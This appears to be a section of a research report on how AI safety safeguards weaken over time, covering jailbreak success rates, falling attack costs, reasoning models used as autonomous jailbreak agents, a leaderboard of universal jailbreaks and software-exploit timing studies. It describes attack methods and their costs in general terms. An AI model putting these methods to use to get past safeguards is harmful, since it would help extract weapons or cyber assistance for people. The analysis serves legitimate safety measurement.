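A provider that tested a frozen model in August 2025 and again in November would have found no decay caused by better attackers, and might have concluded that its safeguards were holding up. Tests just before and just after 20 April 2026 might have shown the attack success rate rising from 20% to 27%. The individual steps are uncertain because the range of error on each score is around ten points wide.

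A model's gain in attacking skill may also be larger or smaller than its gain in general ability. In July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cybersecurity. Neither result measures how well Kimi K3 writes jailbreaks, which a provider would have to test by running it against its own model.

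### Falling prices and extra tries

Attackers also benefit when an existing level of ability becomes cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated the cost from the number of tokens a model used (the word fragments by which hosts charge) and the lowest price available at the time. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. Among open-weight models alone, it fell about 4.6-fold a year on both science and mathematics, though the data are consistent with anything from twofold to about tenfold.

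The price of reaching the top range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the bottom range fell only 1.7-fold. The price therefore drops fastest for the recent abilities that make a free model a better attacker.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a similar overall rate of five- to tenfold. In its example, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, fell threefold in eight months, mainly because the later model used far fewer tokens. Epoch AI had earlier estimated declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, but that analysis compared prices per token and didn't account for the longer answers of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply.

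Open models can also be much cheaper than the closed models they catch up with. AISI calculated the cost per task on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who doesn't want to use a hosting company can wait a little longer for a model that runs on a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI estimates that such models match the frontier within a year.

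Cheaper tries raise the ASR even if the attacker model stays the same. Suppose an attacker can afford 25 tries per request and succeeds on 20% of requests. A year later, after a 4.6-fold fall in price, the same money buys 115 tries. If every try on every request has the same independent chance of success, the ASR rises to 64%. If 70 of every 100 requests never succeed and the other 30 are equally vulnerable, it rises only to 30%. On the median curve, the first increase is equivalent to a gain of 1.1 in the attacker's log-odds and the second to a gain of 0.3, so a year of falling prices could raise the ASR about as much as a year of better attacker models, or considerably less.

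The attacker also has to pay for the target's replies, and developers rarely change the price of an existing proprietary model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. If the target's replies make up half the cost of a try, then after a 4.6-fold fall in the price of the attacker model, the same budget buys only 41 tries, and the ASR in the example rises to between 25% and 31%. Cheaper tokens also don't help the attacker get around account bans.

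Adding the full effect of falling prices to the full effect of better models would double-count some of the gains, because some of the measured improvement in models comes from spending more on each answer. Among the best-value models, log-odds on the science benchmark rose by 1.3 a year overall but by only 0.68 at a constant price. An attacker on a fixed budget can spend the savings from lower prices on a stronger, more expensive model or on more tries with a cheap one, but can't spend the same money on both.

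### Reasoning models as unsupervised attackers

Skilled labour used to be a large part of the cost of an attack. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether reasoning models could replace it. They gave four of them a single set of instructions and left them to hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Two of the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, were open-weight; the others were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini. The attackers tried to get the targets to comply with 70 harmful requests in areas such as cybercrime, weapons and poisons. Three models scored every reply from 0 to 5 for harm, with 5 reserved for detailed, usable help. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, but the judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' scores on a sample of 100 replies.

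The overall success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. Any of 360 replies per request could have earned that score, so the rate is a poor guide to how a particular target would fare. DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, gave top-scoring help on 63 requests, and the other eight targets together added only five more.

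Resistance varied widely between the target models. At least one attacker got top-scoring help from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests and from GPT-4o on 61%, but from OpenAI's o4-mini on 34% and from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, or two requests. This agrees with AISI's finding that a developer's effort explains much of a model's resistance. It also means that the headline figure doesn't describe the risk for customers of either the best-protected or the worst-protected service.

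The attackers differed nearly as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one of the nine targets on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. General ability doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two open-weight attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, since Epoch AI rates the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B slightly above the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 (the experiment may have used other versions). A new free model with a record benchmark score may therefore be a poor attacker until someone adjusts its instructions or trains it for the task.

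Two control experiments support the claim that the attackers' reasoning mattered. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the harmful requests directly to the targets, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring help on only about 4% of them. They also used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker, with the same instructions and a sample of the requests. It obtained top scores in 4 of 900 replies (0.4%), compared with 2.3% to 7.9% for the reasoning models, depending on the subject of the request. The difference is large, but one non-reasoning model is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

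Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models gets better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. Their experiment tested only four attackers, all at one time, so it can't show such a trend. It does show that by 2025 a freely downloadable model could jailbreak several widely used targets without an expert to guide it. Panfilov's larger comparison is better evidence for the trend.

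They also found that a simple defence, adding a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received, cut DeepSeek-R1's top-scoring results to 5 in 900 on a sample of ten requests. The average of its highest harm scores fell from 4.0 to 2.6. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt to the instruction, and the researchers didn't measure how many harmless requests the instruction would make the target refuse.

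## What tests of older and newer models show

The decay rates in the last section were calculated rather than observed. To observe decay directly, a tester would have to keep one model snapshot unchanged and attack it again every few months as better attacker models came out. No such study seems to have been published, though providers may have run one privately. Researchers have instead tested new models around launch, or attacked old and new models on the same date. Their results are good evidence that the best new safeguards are much stronger than earlier ones, but only indirect evidence of what happens to a safeguard that stays the same.

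### Repeated tests of one model

Existing repeat tests identify models by name, but a provider can change the model behind a name. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tracked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks and found that their performance changed considerably, sometimes for the worse. OpenAI could update both services between tests, so the changes most likely came from the target models.

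*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) comes closer, because it measures how often an attack succeeds in making a model act on spoofed instructions. In three sessions on 14 August 2026, GPT-4.1 mini did so in 148 of 150, 146 of 150 and 92 of 93 trials, so the result was repeatable within a day. Over longer periods, GPT-5.4 seemed to lose a severe weakness and GPT-5.2 seemed to acquire one. But the test scripts and wording had also changed, and nobody can tell whether OpenAI patched the models, replaced them or did nothing. GPT-4.1 mini would also be a poor subject for a study of decay, because it already fails about 98% of the time and could hardly get worse.

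Two runs of an unchanged model can differ by chance, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two independent samples of the same model to measure how large that difference is. Most jailbreak tests are small enough for this noise to matter a great deal. On the median curve, the release of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 might have raised a frozen model's attack success rate (ASR) from 20% to 27%. With 50 requests before the release and 50 after it, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, larger than the 7-point change. To detect the change four times out of five, a tester would need about 570 requests on each date, or fewer if the requests were the same both times.

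Tests of research defences provide some evidence that an unchanged safeguard can fail against a better attacker. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study whose attacks beat 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero. This isn't quite decay, because the later attacks worked by being adapted to each defence, which somebody could have done on the day it was published. A safeguard can seem to weaken over time simply because the first test was weaker than the second.

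*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reconstructs which jailbreaks were popular on each day of 2023 from the votes on JailbreakChat, a public site for sharing them. It assumes that novices pick prompts with many votes and that experienced users pick those gaining votes fastest. Testers could also run these prompts in date order against a filter from January 2023 to see how well it handles the year's new jailbreaks. This wouldn't show the effect of stronger attacker models, because the record covers only jailbreaks that users shared with one another.

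### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute tested two systems around their release, six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers to requests about biological misuse. This took ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times the effort. The first jailbreak exploited a weakness that was already public, while the second had to be new. Both worked about equally well.

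A difference this large is unlikely to be luck, even though search times vary a lot. If an expert has a constant chance per hour of finding a jailbreak and needs seven hours on average, one search in ten will finish within 45 minutes and one in ten will take more than 16 hours. But if two systems were equally strong, the later one would take at least forty times as long to jailbreak only about 2% of the time.

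The difference is harder to interpret. The institute doesn't name the systems, which may come from different developers, and it chose one of the most heavily defended subjects. Recent systems vary so much in how well they resist attack that another pair might have shown much less progress. The ten minutes also don't include the work of discovering the publicly known weakness. If somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

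Each system has only one figure, from about the time of its release, so the comparison can't show whether the seven hours had fallen to three a year later.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost of jailbreaking a model in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports attacks with the same tools on the flagship models of four developers. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced tester put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

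To save money, the team first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that passed again went on to the full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
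|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 if one exists |

About one in 16 random candidates was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with more than three in four of the expert's candidates. Someone with that expert's knowledge would usually succeed on the first or second attempt. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had found.

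The dollar figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. The $58 is the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The team also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single jailbreak, counting near-copies as one. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, this estimate is $206, whereas FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but a tester who switched methods between two dates could mistake the difference for a large change in the safeguard.

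The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If none of n random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. After 1,000 failures, the rate is probably below 0.3%, which means an attacker would need to try more than 333 candidates on average. Timm's team converted such a limit into dollars. The bound therefore depends on how long the team searched, and it is the same for both models in all five domains. If the real cost of breaking Fable 5 fell from $500,000 to $50,000 over a year, the same test would probably give "over $14,200" both times.

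The attacks also never changed in response to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they are expensive, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. Government testers, who could adapt their attacks, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, often within hours. Adaptation matters even more for measuring decay, because a better attacker model is better at revising an attack after a refusal, and a fixed list of attacks doesn't capture that improvement. Running the July 2026 list against the same snapshot in 2027 would therefore miss most of the decay this report is about.

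A last difficulty is that the automated judge misses many successful attacks. On 600 responses that people had labelled, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. Successful answers from a very good jailbreak are probably easier to recognise, since the judge did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, these errors weaken the evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have none.

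### Old and new models on the same date

Timm and colleagues had tested the previous models from three of the developers two weeks earlier. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the test couldn't distinguish these models from their successors. In biology, the expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, while Grok 4.5 had none. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The team attributes the Anthropic and OpenAI models' resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences, which the two companies introduced in May and July 2025.

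*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer span of models. It re-evaluated 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. The attack success rate was generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Small models sometimes had lower rates than large ones, but only because they couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks and gave useless answers.

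Old attacks work less well on newer models. Developers can train models against published attacks, so we would expect this even if newer models were no better at resisting unfamiliar ones. Selection also exaggerates the trend. Researchers publish attacks that worked on the models available at the time, so only the older models are sure to do badly against them.

A model's age also determines how many attacks its developer could have prepared for. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 30 attack methods published between 2023 and 2025, most of which need only ordinary access to the model. A model version frozen in early 2023 has been trained against almost none of them.

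A high ASR on an old model doesn't by itself show that its safeguards have decayed, because the model may have been just as weak when it came out. Suppose today's best free attacker succeeds on 60% of requests against a model from 2024 and on 20% against a model from 2026. If the best free attacker of 2024 also succeeds on 60% against the older model, its safeguards haven't decayed. If the 2024 attacker succeeds on only 25%, the ASR against the older model has risen by 35 points. A tester has to run both attackers on the older model to tell these cases apart. OpenAI's replay of GPT-Red's attacks on earlier GPT-5 models used only one attacker, so it showed that the older models were weaker than newer ones but couldn't show whether their safeguards had decayed since release.

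Huang's team arranged both the models and the jailbreak methods by date, which in principle makes it possible to test one fixed model against methods from successive years. The trend they report, however, is between models. Even testing a fixed model this way would reveal little about the effect of attacker models, since later methods aren't always stronger and many don't use an attacker model.

### Why cost is a better measure than one success rate

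Old papers are a poor substitute for re-testing the same snapshot, because their success rates rarely measure the same thing. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating harmful requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model judged the answers. Huang and colleagues tested eight earlier judging methods on 330 human-labelled responses and found that the methods' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. Papers also differ in how much searching they allow an attack. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, and *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that the success rates of some conversational attacks partly reflect how much searching the tester allowed.

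Using the same judge and the same budget in every test would fix this, but a single ASR would still be a poor measure of how safeguards weaken over time. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of a model that complies at once and another that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second takes ten times the effort to break.

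The same thing happens to one model over time. Suppose each try has a 30% chance of success, and a better attacker later raises it to 60%. The ASR within ten tries rises from 97% to almost 100%, too small a change for an ordinary test to detect, while the average number of tries needed falls from 3.3 to 1.7. Now suppose the chance per try rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A test with ten tries at each of 100 requests will probably report 0% both times, although an attacker now needs a tenth as many tries on average.

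Measuring an attack's cost in money also accounts for falling attacker model prices, which an ASR with a fixed number of tries leaves out. If the attacker needs half as many tries and each try costs 4.6 times less, the cost per success falls about ninefold. *TRACE* (2026) calculates this cost by dividing the average spending per request by the ASR, so an attack that costs $2 per request and succeeds on 40% of requests costs $5 per success. It then divides the result by the cost of breaking the same model without its defences. This ratio should be useful for studying decay because a general fall in prices affects both costs and largely cancels out, leaving the extra effort that the safeguard imposes.

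Ehghaghi's team measures effort as computation, counting the arithmetic operations of the target, the judge and any attacker model. For each attack, it plots the share of requests for which the attack succeeds against the average computation spent, and finds how much computation it takes to succeed on half of them. The team tested ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters, using three types of attack and at most ten queries per request.

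Its comparison of Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training shows that a single attack success rate (ASR) can miss differences between models. Against ready-made jailbreak templates, the ASRs were nearly the same, at 86% and 83%, but breaking half of the requests took 16% more computation on the safety-trained version. When an attacker model revised its prompts after each reply, the extra training cut the ASR from 98% to 75%. At small compute budgets, however, the original model was harder to break, so a test that stopped early would have ranked it as safer. Against an attack that uses the target's internal calculations, the safety-trained model did worse at every budget.

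Computation is also an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to attack. The attack that used the most computation needed 20 times as much to succeed on half of the requests against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. But the larger model is about 15 times the size and takes correspondingly more computation to run, which accounts for most of the increase. Someone attacking a hosted model pays the provider's price per word, regardless of how much computation the provider uses. The effect of the target's size matters less for a frozen snapshot, whose size is constant, but the attacker model's size may change between tests. None of the team's attacks adapted to a particular defence.

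Combining success and effort into one score can hide how much effort an attack took. The score in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful attack between 0.8 and 1 point, depending on how many steps it took. A safeguard that forced every attacker to use the whole step budget would therefore lower the score by at most a fifth. It is better to report success and effort separately, and to search long enough to measure the effort required instead of only a lower bound.

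### A benchmark frozen at one date

Some testers deliberately keep the attacks the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the industry consortium MLCommons that gives eight open-weight models 264 harmful prompts, first in plain form and then rewritten using 11 known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% with the rewritten ones.

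The previous version of the benchmark, from October 2025, found a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models have become safer, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between versions. The three smaller models in the new test had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result, so the choice of models probably accounts for much of the drop. Three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't read.

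The judge's reliability is uncertain. On responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't hold across the whole benchmark. If it did, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, but it flagged 18.65%. The labelled responses were evidently not typical, so the judge's error rates on the full benchmark remain unknown. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise and put more trust in comparisons between models.

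A frozen benchmark can't detect safeguards weakening as attackers improve. If someone reran version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark in 2027 on the same eight sets of weights, the results should be the same apart from noise, however good attackers had become. It can show whether newer models handle a fixed set of known attacks better, and MLCommons keeps the prompts secret so that developers can't simply train on them. The benchmark would also be a good control for a hosted model, as January's attacker was for Model A.

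### How far the evidence goes

Even without direct observation, the claim that a deployed model's safeguards weaken over time is well supported. In Panfilov's experiment, stronger attackers generally did better against the same target, and freely available attackers keep improving. A provider would need evidence to assume that its own model is an exception, as the early Llama models were.

How fast safeguards weaken is much less certain. No one has published a test of the calculated doubling times of five or six months against a deployed snapshot with its filters and account bans in place. The figures for new models can't fill this gap because they measure only a safeguard's initial strength.

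The initial cost of breaking a safeguard may matter more than how fast that cost falls. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 to break at launch and the cost halves every six months. After a year, breaking it still costs $12,500, over 200 times the July 2026 figure for Grok 4.5. This hypothetical example shows how newer models can be far better protected than older ones even while every model version is losing protection.

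FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release and to revise its attacks as techniques advance. If it kept Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the test, ran the July 2026 attacks alongside the new ones and added adaptive attackers, it could produce the missing measurements within a year or two. Testing an old open-weight model would be quicker, since its weights can't change and a tester could run the best free attackers of 2024, 2025 and 2026 against it in the same week. That would measure only how its trained refusals weaken. To measure how the filters and monitoring around a hosted model weaken, the provider would have to keep an unchanged copy of the whole service and let someone attack it.

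## How long software flaws stay exploitable

Direct measurements of safeguard decay are missing, but security researchers have timed comparable events in software for about twenty years. They have measured how long a flaw stays secret, whether a program's supply of flaws runs down as people fix them, how soon attackers use a flaw once it has a patch, and how long users take to install the patch. The results range from minus seven days to seven years, mostly because the studies timed different things on different samples.

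### How long a secret flaw stays secret

A zero-day is a flaw with no public patch, so it threatens even users who install every update. Someone who finds one can report it to the vendor, or keep it secret and write an exploit for it. Outsiders rarely see collections of secret exploits, but the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained one private group's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses those records to estimate how long it takes for an outsider to publicly reveal the flaw behind such an exploit.

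The researchers drew a survival curve, which shows the share of exploits whose flaws are still not public after a given time. The half-life is the time it takes for half of those flaws to become public.

Many of the exploits were still secret when the records ended in March 2016. Leaving them out would make exploits look short-lived, since the longest-lasting ones are the most likely to still be secret. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each exploit only for as long as the researchers could follow it. Suppose outsiders reveal two of ten exploits within a year of their discovery. The group found two of the remaining eight only a year before the records end, so nobody knows what happens to them next. Outsiders reveal one of the other six during the second year. The estimated share still secret after two years is 8/10 × 5/6, or 67%. Subtracting the three known losses from ten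 would give 70%, which assumes that the two exploits that the researchers could no longer follow stayed secret.

Ablon and Bogart applied this method to 127 of the exploits. The half-life was 5.07 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 7.6 years. To calculate a mean, they had to extend the curve beyond the end of the data, and for this they assumed that outsiders reveal the remaining exploits at a constant rate:

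share still secret after t years = e^(−t / 6.9)

The mean is then 6.9 years and the half-life is 6.9 × ln 2, or 4.8 years. A constant rate also implies that a flaw that has stayed secret for eight years is as likely to come out in the next year as one that somebody found last week. The assumption fits well except at the start, when exploits came out somewhat faster:

| Share of exploits revealed | Observed time | Time at a constant rate |
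|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 75% | 9.5 years | 9.6 years |

Some of the flaws may have been easy to find and come out early, leaving the harder ones, but nothing in the records identifies the easy ones. The type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference, though only a large difference would have shown in a sample this small.

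The study's other widely quoted figure is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. This looks inconsistent with the survival curve, since a constant rate with a mean of 6.9 years would give 13.5% a year. The lower figure comes from a wider group of exploits, including some that vendors had accidentally disabled while revising their code. It is also a median of yearly results that varied a lot, and a median doesn't reflect how high the highest rates were. The 90-day figures have the same problem, since their median of 0.87% compounds to only 3.4% over a year. The survival curve is probably the better guide to whether a particular exploit will still be secret next year.

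Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most exploits stop working because programmers revise the code, and less often because another researcher discovers the flaw. None of them believed that a customer had exposed an exploit by using it, although they seldom learn what customers do with their purchases. This evidence all comes from one skilled group before 2016, and the data omit 20 to 30 recent exploits that were still too sensitive to share. Exploits for flaws the group had bought from outsiders lasted only about 1.4 years on average, so another group's stock could have a much shorter half-life.

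### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Fixing a flaw leaves attackers with one fewer to find, which matters much more if few others remain. Suppose researchers find ten flaws in each of two programs in the first year. One program started with 20 flaws, and the researchers find half of those remaining each year, so they find five in the second year and two or three in the third. The other started with 1,000, and they find 1% of those remaining each year, so they still find nine or ten in the fifth year. If the vendor fixes every flaw they find, the first program soon becomes fairly safe, but the second remains almost as vulnerable as it was.

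In the second program the yearly counts would look constant, and Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out this pattern in real software, though he did not establish it either. If discovery does continue at a constant rate, the great effort of finding and patching flaws may bring little improvement. RAND's low rate of rediscovery doesn't show whether the rate is constant, because two groups will seldom find the same flaw if flaws are plentiful, or if they are few and very hard to find.

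*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reported strong statistical evidence that the discovery of flaws slowed over time in OpenBSD, a free operating system, based on fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Even so, old flaws took a long time to surface. Of the flaws that people reported during the study, 62% had been there when it began. Ozment had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), but later added a note that the depletion of flaws starts later in OpenBSD's life and proceeds more slowly.

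In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with age, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. The improvement therefore seems to come more from removing old flaws than from better programming.

A falling count can also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined security fixes in Mozilla's software and in two web server programs, Apache and Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. The counts don't show whether people left because there was less to fix or fixes fell because people left. Slow depletion of flaws seems the more likely explanation for OpenBSD and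 Firefox, but these projects are closely watched, and other software may not improve in the same way.

Attackers take considerably longer to find the first flaws in a program than to find later ones, even though the first ought to be the easiest to find. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied the period between a version's release and the disclosure of its fourth flaw. Clark, Blaze and Smith report in *Blood in the Water* that this slow early period, or "honeymoon", occurs in virtually every kind of widely used software. Clark and colleagues concluded that properties outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality does. The most likely such property is how well attackers know the code.

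A program can have a honeymoon, an early period with few or no reported flaws, even if its supply of flaws runs down slowly. The rate of discovery depends on how many flaws remain and on the chance of finding each one. At first, attackers may learn the program faster than the vendor can fix it, so the rate rises. Once they know it well, fixes can bring the rate down. A vendor that hears of no flaws in the first few months therefore has little reason to think the program is sound.

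### How soon attackers use a known flaw

The best-known time-to-exploit figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023.

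The mean can be negative because days are counted from the patch, and attackers often use a flaw before the vendor fixes it. Suppose attackers first use three flaws 40, 20 and 5 days before their patches, and two others 10 and 20 days after. The mean is (−40 − 20 − 5 + 10 + 20) / 5, or −7 days, although none of the attacks began a week before its patch. If investigators later learn that the earliest attack began 90 days before the patch instead of 40, the mean falls to −17 days, even though the attackers did nothing differently.

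Better detection could explain some of the fall. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that companies have become better at detecting zero-days, and that many dates of first use are unknown or known only to the month or quarter. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), posted on Google's security forum, reports that attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample before a patch was available.

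The mean is also sensitive to late attacks. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, the 5-day figure for 2023 excludes 15 flaws that attackers were unusually slow to use, and including them would raise it to 47 days. This is hard to reconcile with the sample, because those 15 flaws would have to average more than a year to raise the mean of all 138 that much, and only two took longer than six months. Either Mandiant averaged over a smaller group or prog.world's account is mistaken. The downward trend in the series is more credible than any single value.

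Other organisations' figures for 2025 differ widely because the organisations start or stop counting at different points. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) confirms Mandiant's estimate of −7 days. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* quotes a mean of 44 days from the credit-rating agency Moody's. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures how long a flaw takes to enter the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) cites the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard.

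| Source | Start | End | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, in Kutscher | Patch | First known attack | Mean of −7 days |
| Moody's, in SecureWorld | Public disclosure | First attack | Mean of 44 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Entry in US catalogue | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 |
| Zero Day Clock, in Coker | Public disclosure | Confirmed attack | Average of a week |

Rapid7's median and mean cover the same flaws, but a few very late entries make the mean more than five times the median.

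All of these samples consist of flaws with a known attack, and most flaws have none. Rapid7 counted confirmed attacks on 146 of the more serious flaws that became public in 2025, or 0.8% of them. A survival curve that tracked all serious flaws until their first known attack would therefore still have been above 99%, far from the 50% that marks a half-life. Time-to-exploit measures how quickly attackers use the flaws they do attack, not how likely they are to attack a given flaw. The samples also over-represent quick attacks, because a report from early 2026 can't include a flaw from 2025 that attackers first use in 2027.

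The Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days used by attackers in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year it has seen over the past five years. So a falling mean does not show that attackers are using many more of them. The count includes only cases that somebody detected and disclosed.

### How long users take to patch

A patch protects only the people who install it. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied the patching of browsers, document readers and similar programs, especially the effect of code shared between programs. If two programs on one computer contain the same flawed code, updating one leaves the flaw in the other. Dumitraș (2015), a co-author, concluded that exploits can be very effective even when they aren't zero-days. Dumitraș also described a conflict that helps explain why updates take time. Installing an update quickly shortens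 the exposure, but it may break other software that depends on the old version.

Researchers can describe this delay with a patching half-life, the time until half of the vulnerable systems have the patch. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the most recent large estimate, a median of 87 days for flaws with known attacks and 107 days for the rest. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws that became public in the previous two years. If organisations patched at a constant rate, the share of flaws with known attacks still open after t days would be 0.5^(t/87), or 95% after a week, 79% after 30 days, 24% after 180 days and 5% after a year.

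Organisations patch flaws with known attacks only 20 days sooner than other flaws. Even for flaws that ransomware gangs have used, SecureWorld gives a median patching time of about 59 days. Moody's Ratings (2026) found that telecommunications and education were among the slower sectors, and that sectors with more known exploited flaws left unpatched for more than 45 days tended to suffer more incidents afterwards.

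Verizon's annual study of data breaches gives a lower median of 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CSO Online (2026). But Verizon also found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical flaws in 2025. The median presumably covers only completed fixes, since a 43-day median for all of those flaws would mean that at least half had been fixed. Leaving out unfixed flaws makes patching look faster than it is, just as leaving out the exploits that were still secret would have shortened RAND's half-life. A heavier workload probably explains part of the slowdown, since Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) describes a significant increase in the number of flaws that organisations must patch.

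### What AI has done to the speed of exploits

Exploits were fairly quick to write before AI could help. In RAND's sample, the median time from finding a usable flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. Nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less, and a tenth took more than 90 days. GPT-5.6's high success rate on CyberGym doesn't show how much time current models save. Measuring that would require comparing how long exploit writers take on similar flaws with and without AI.

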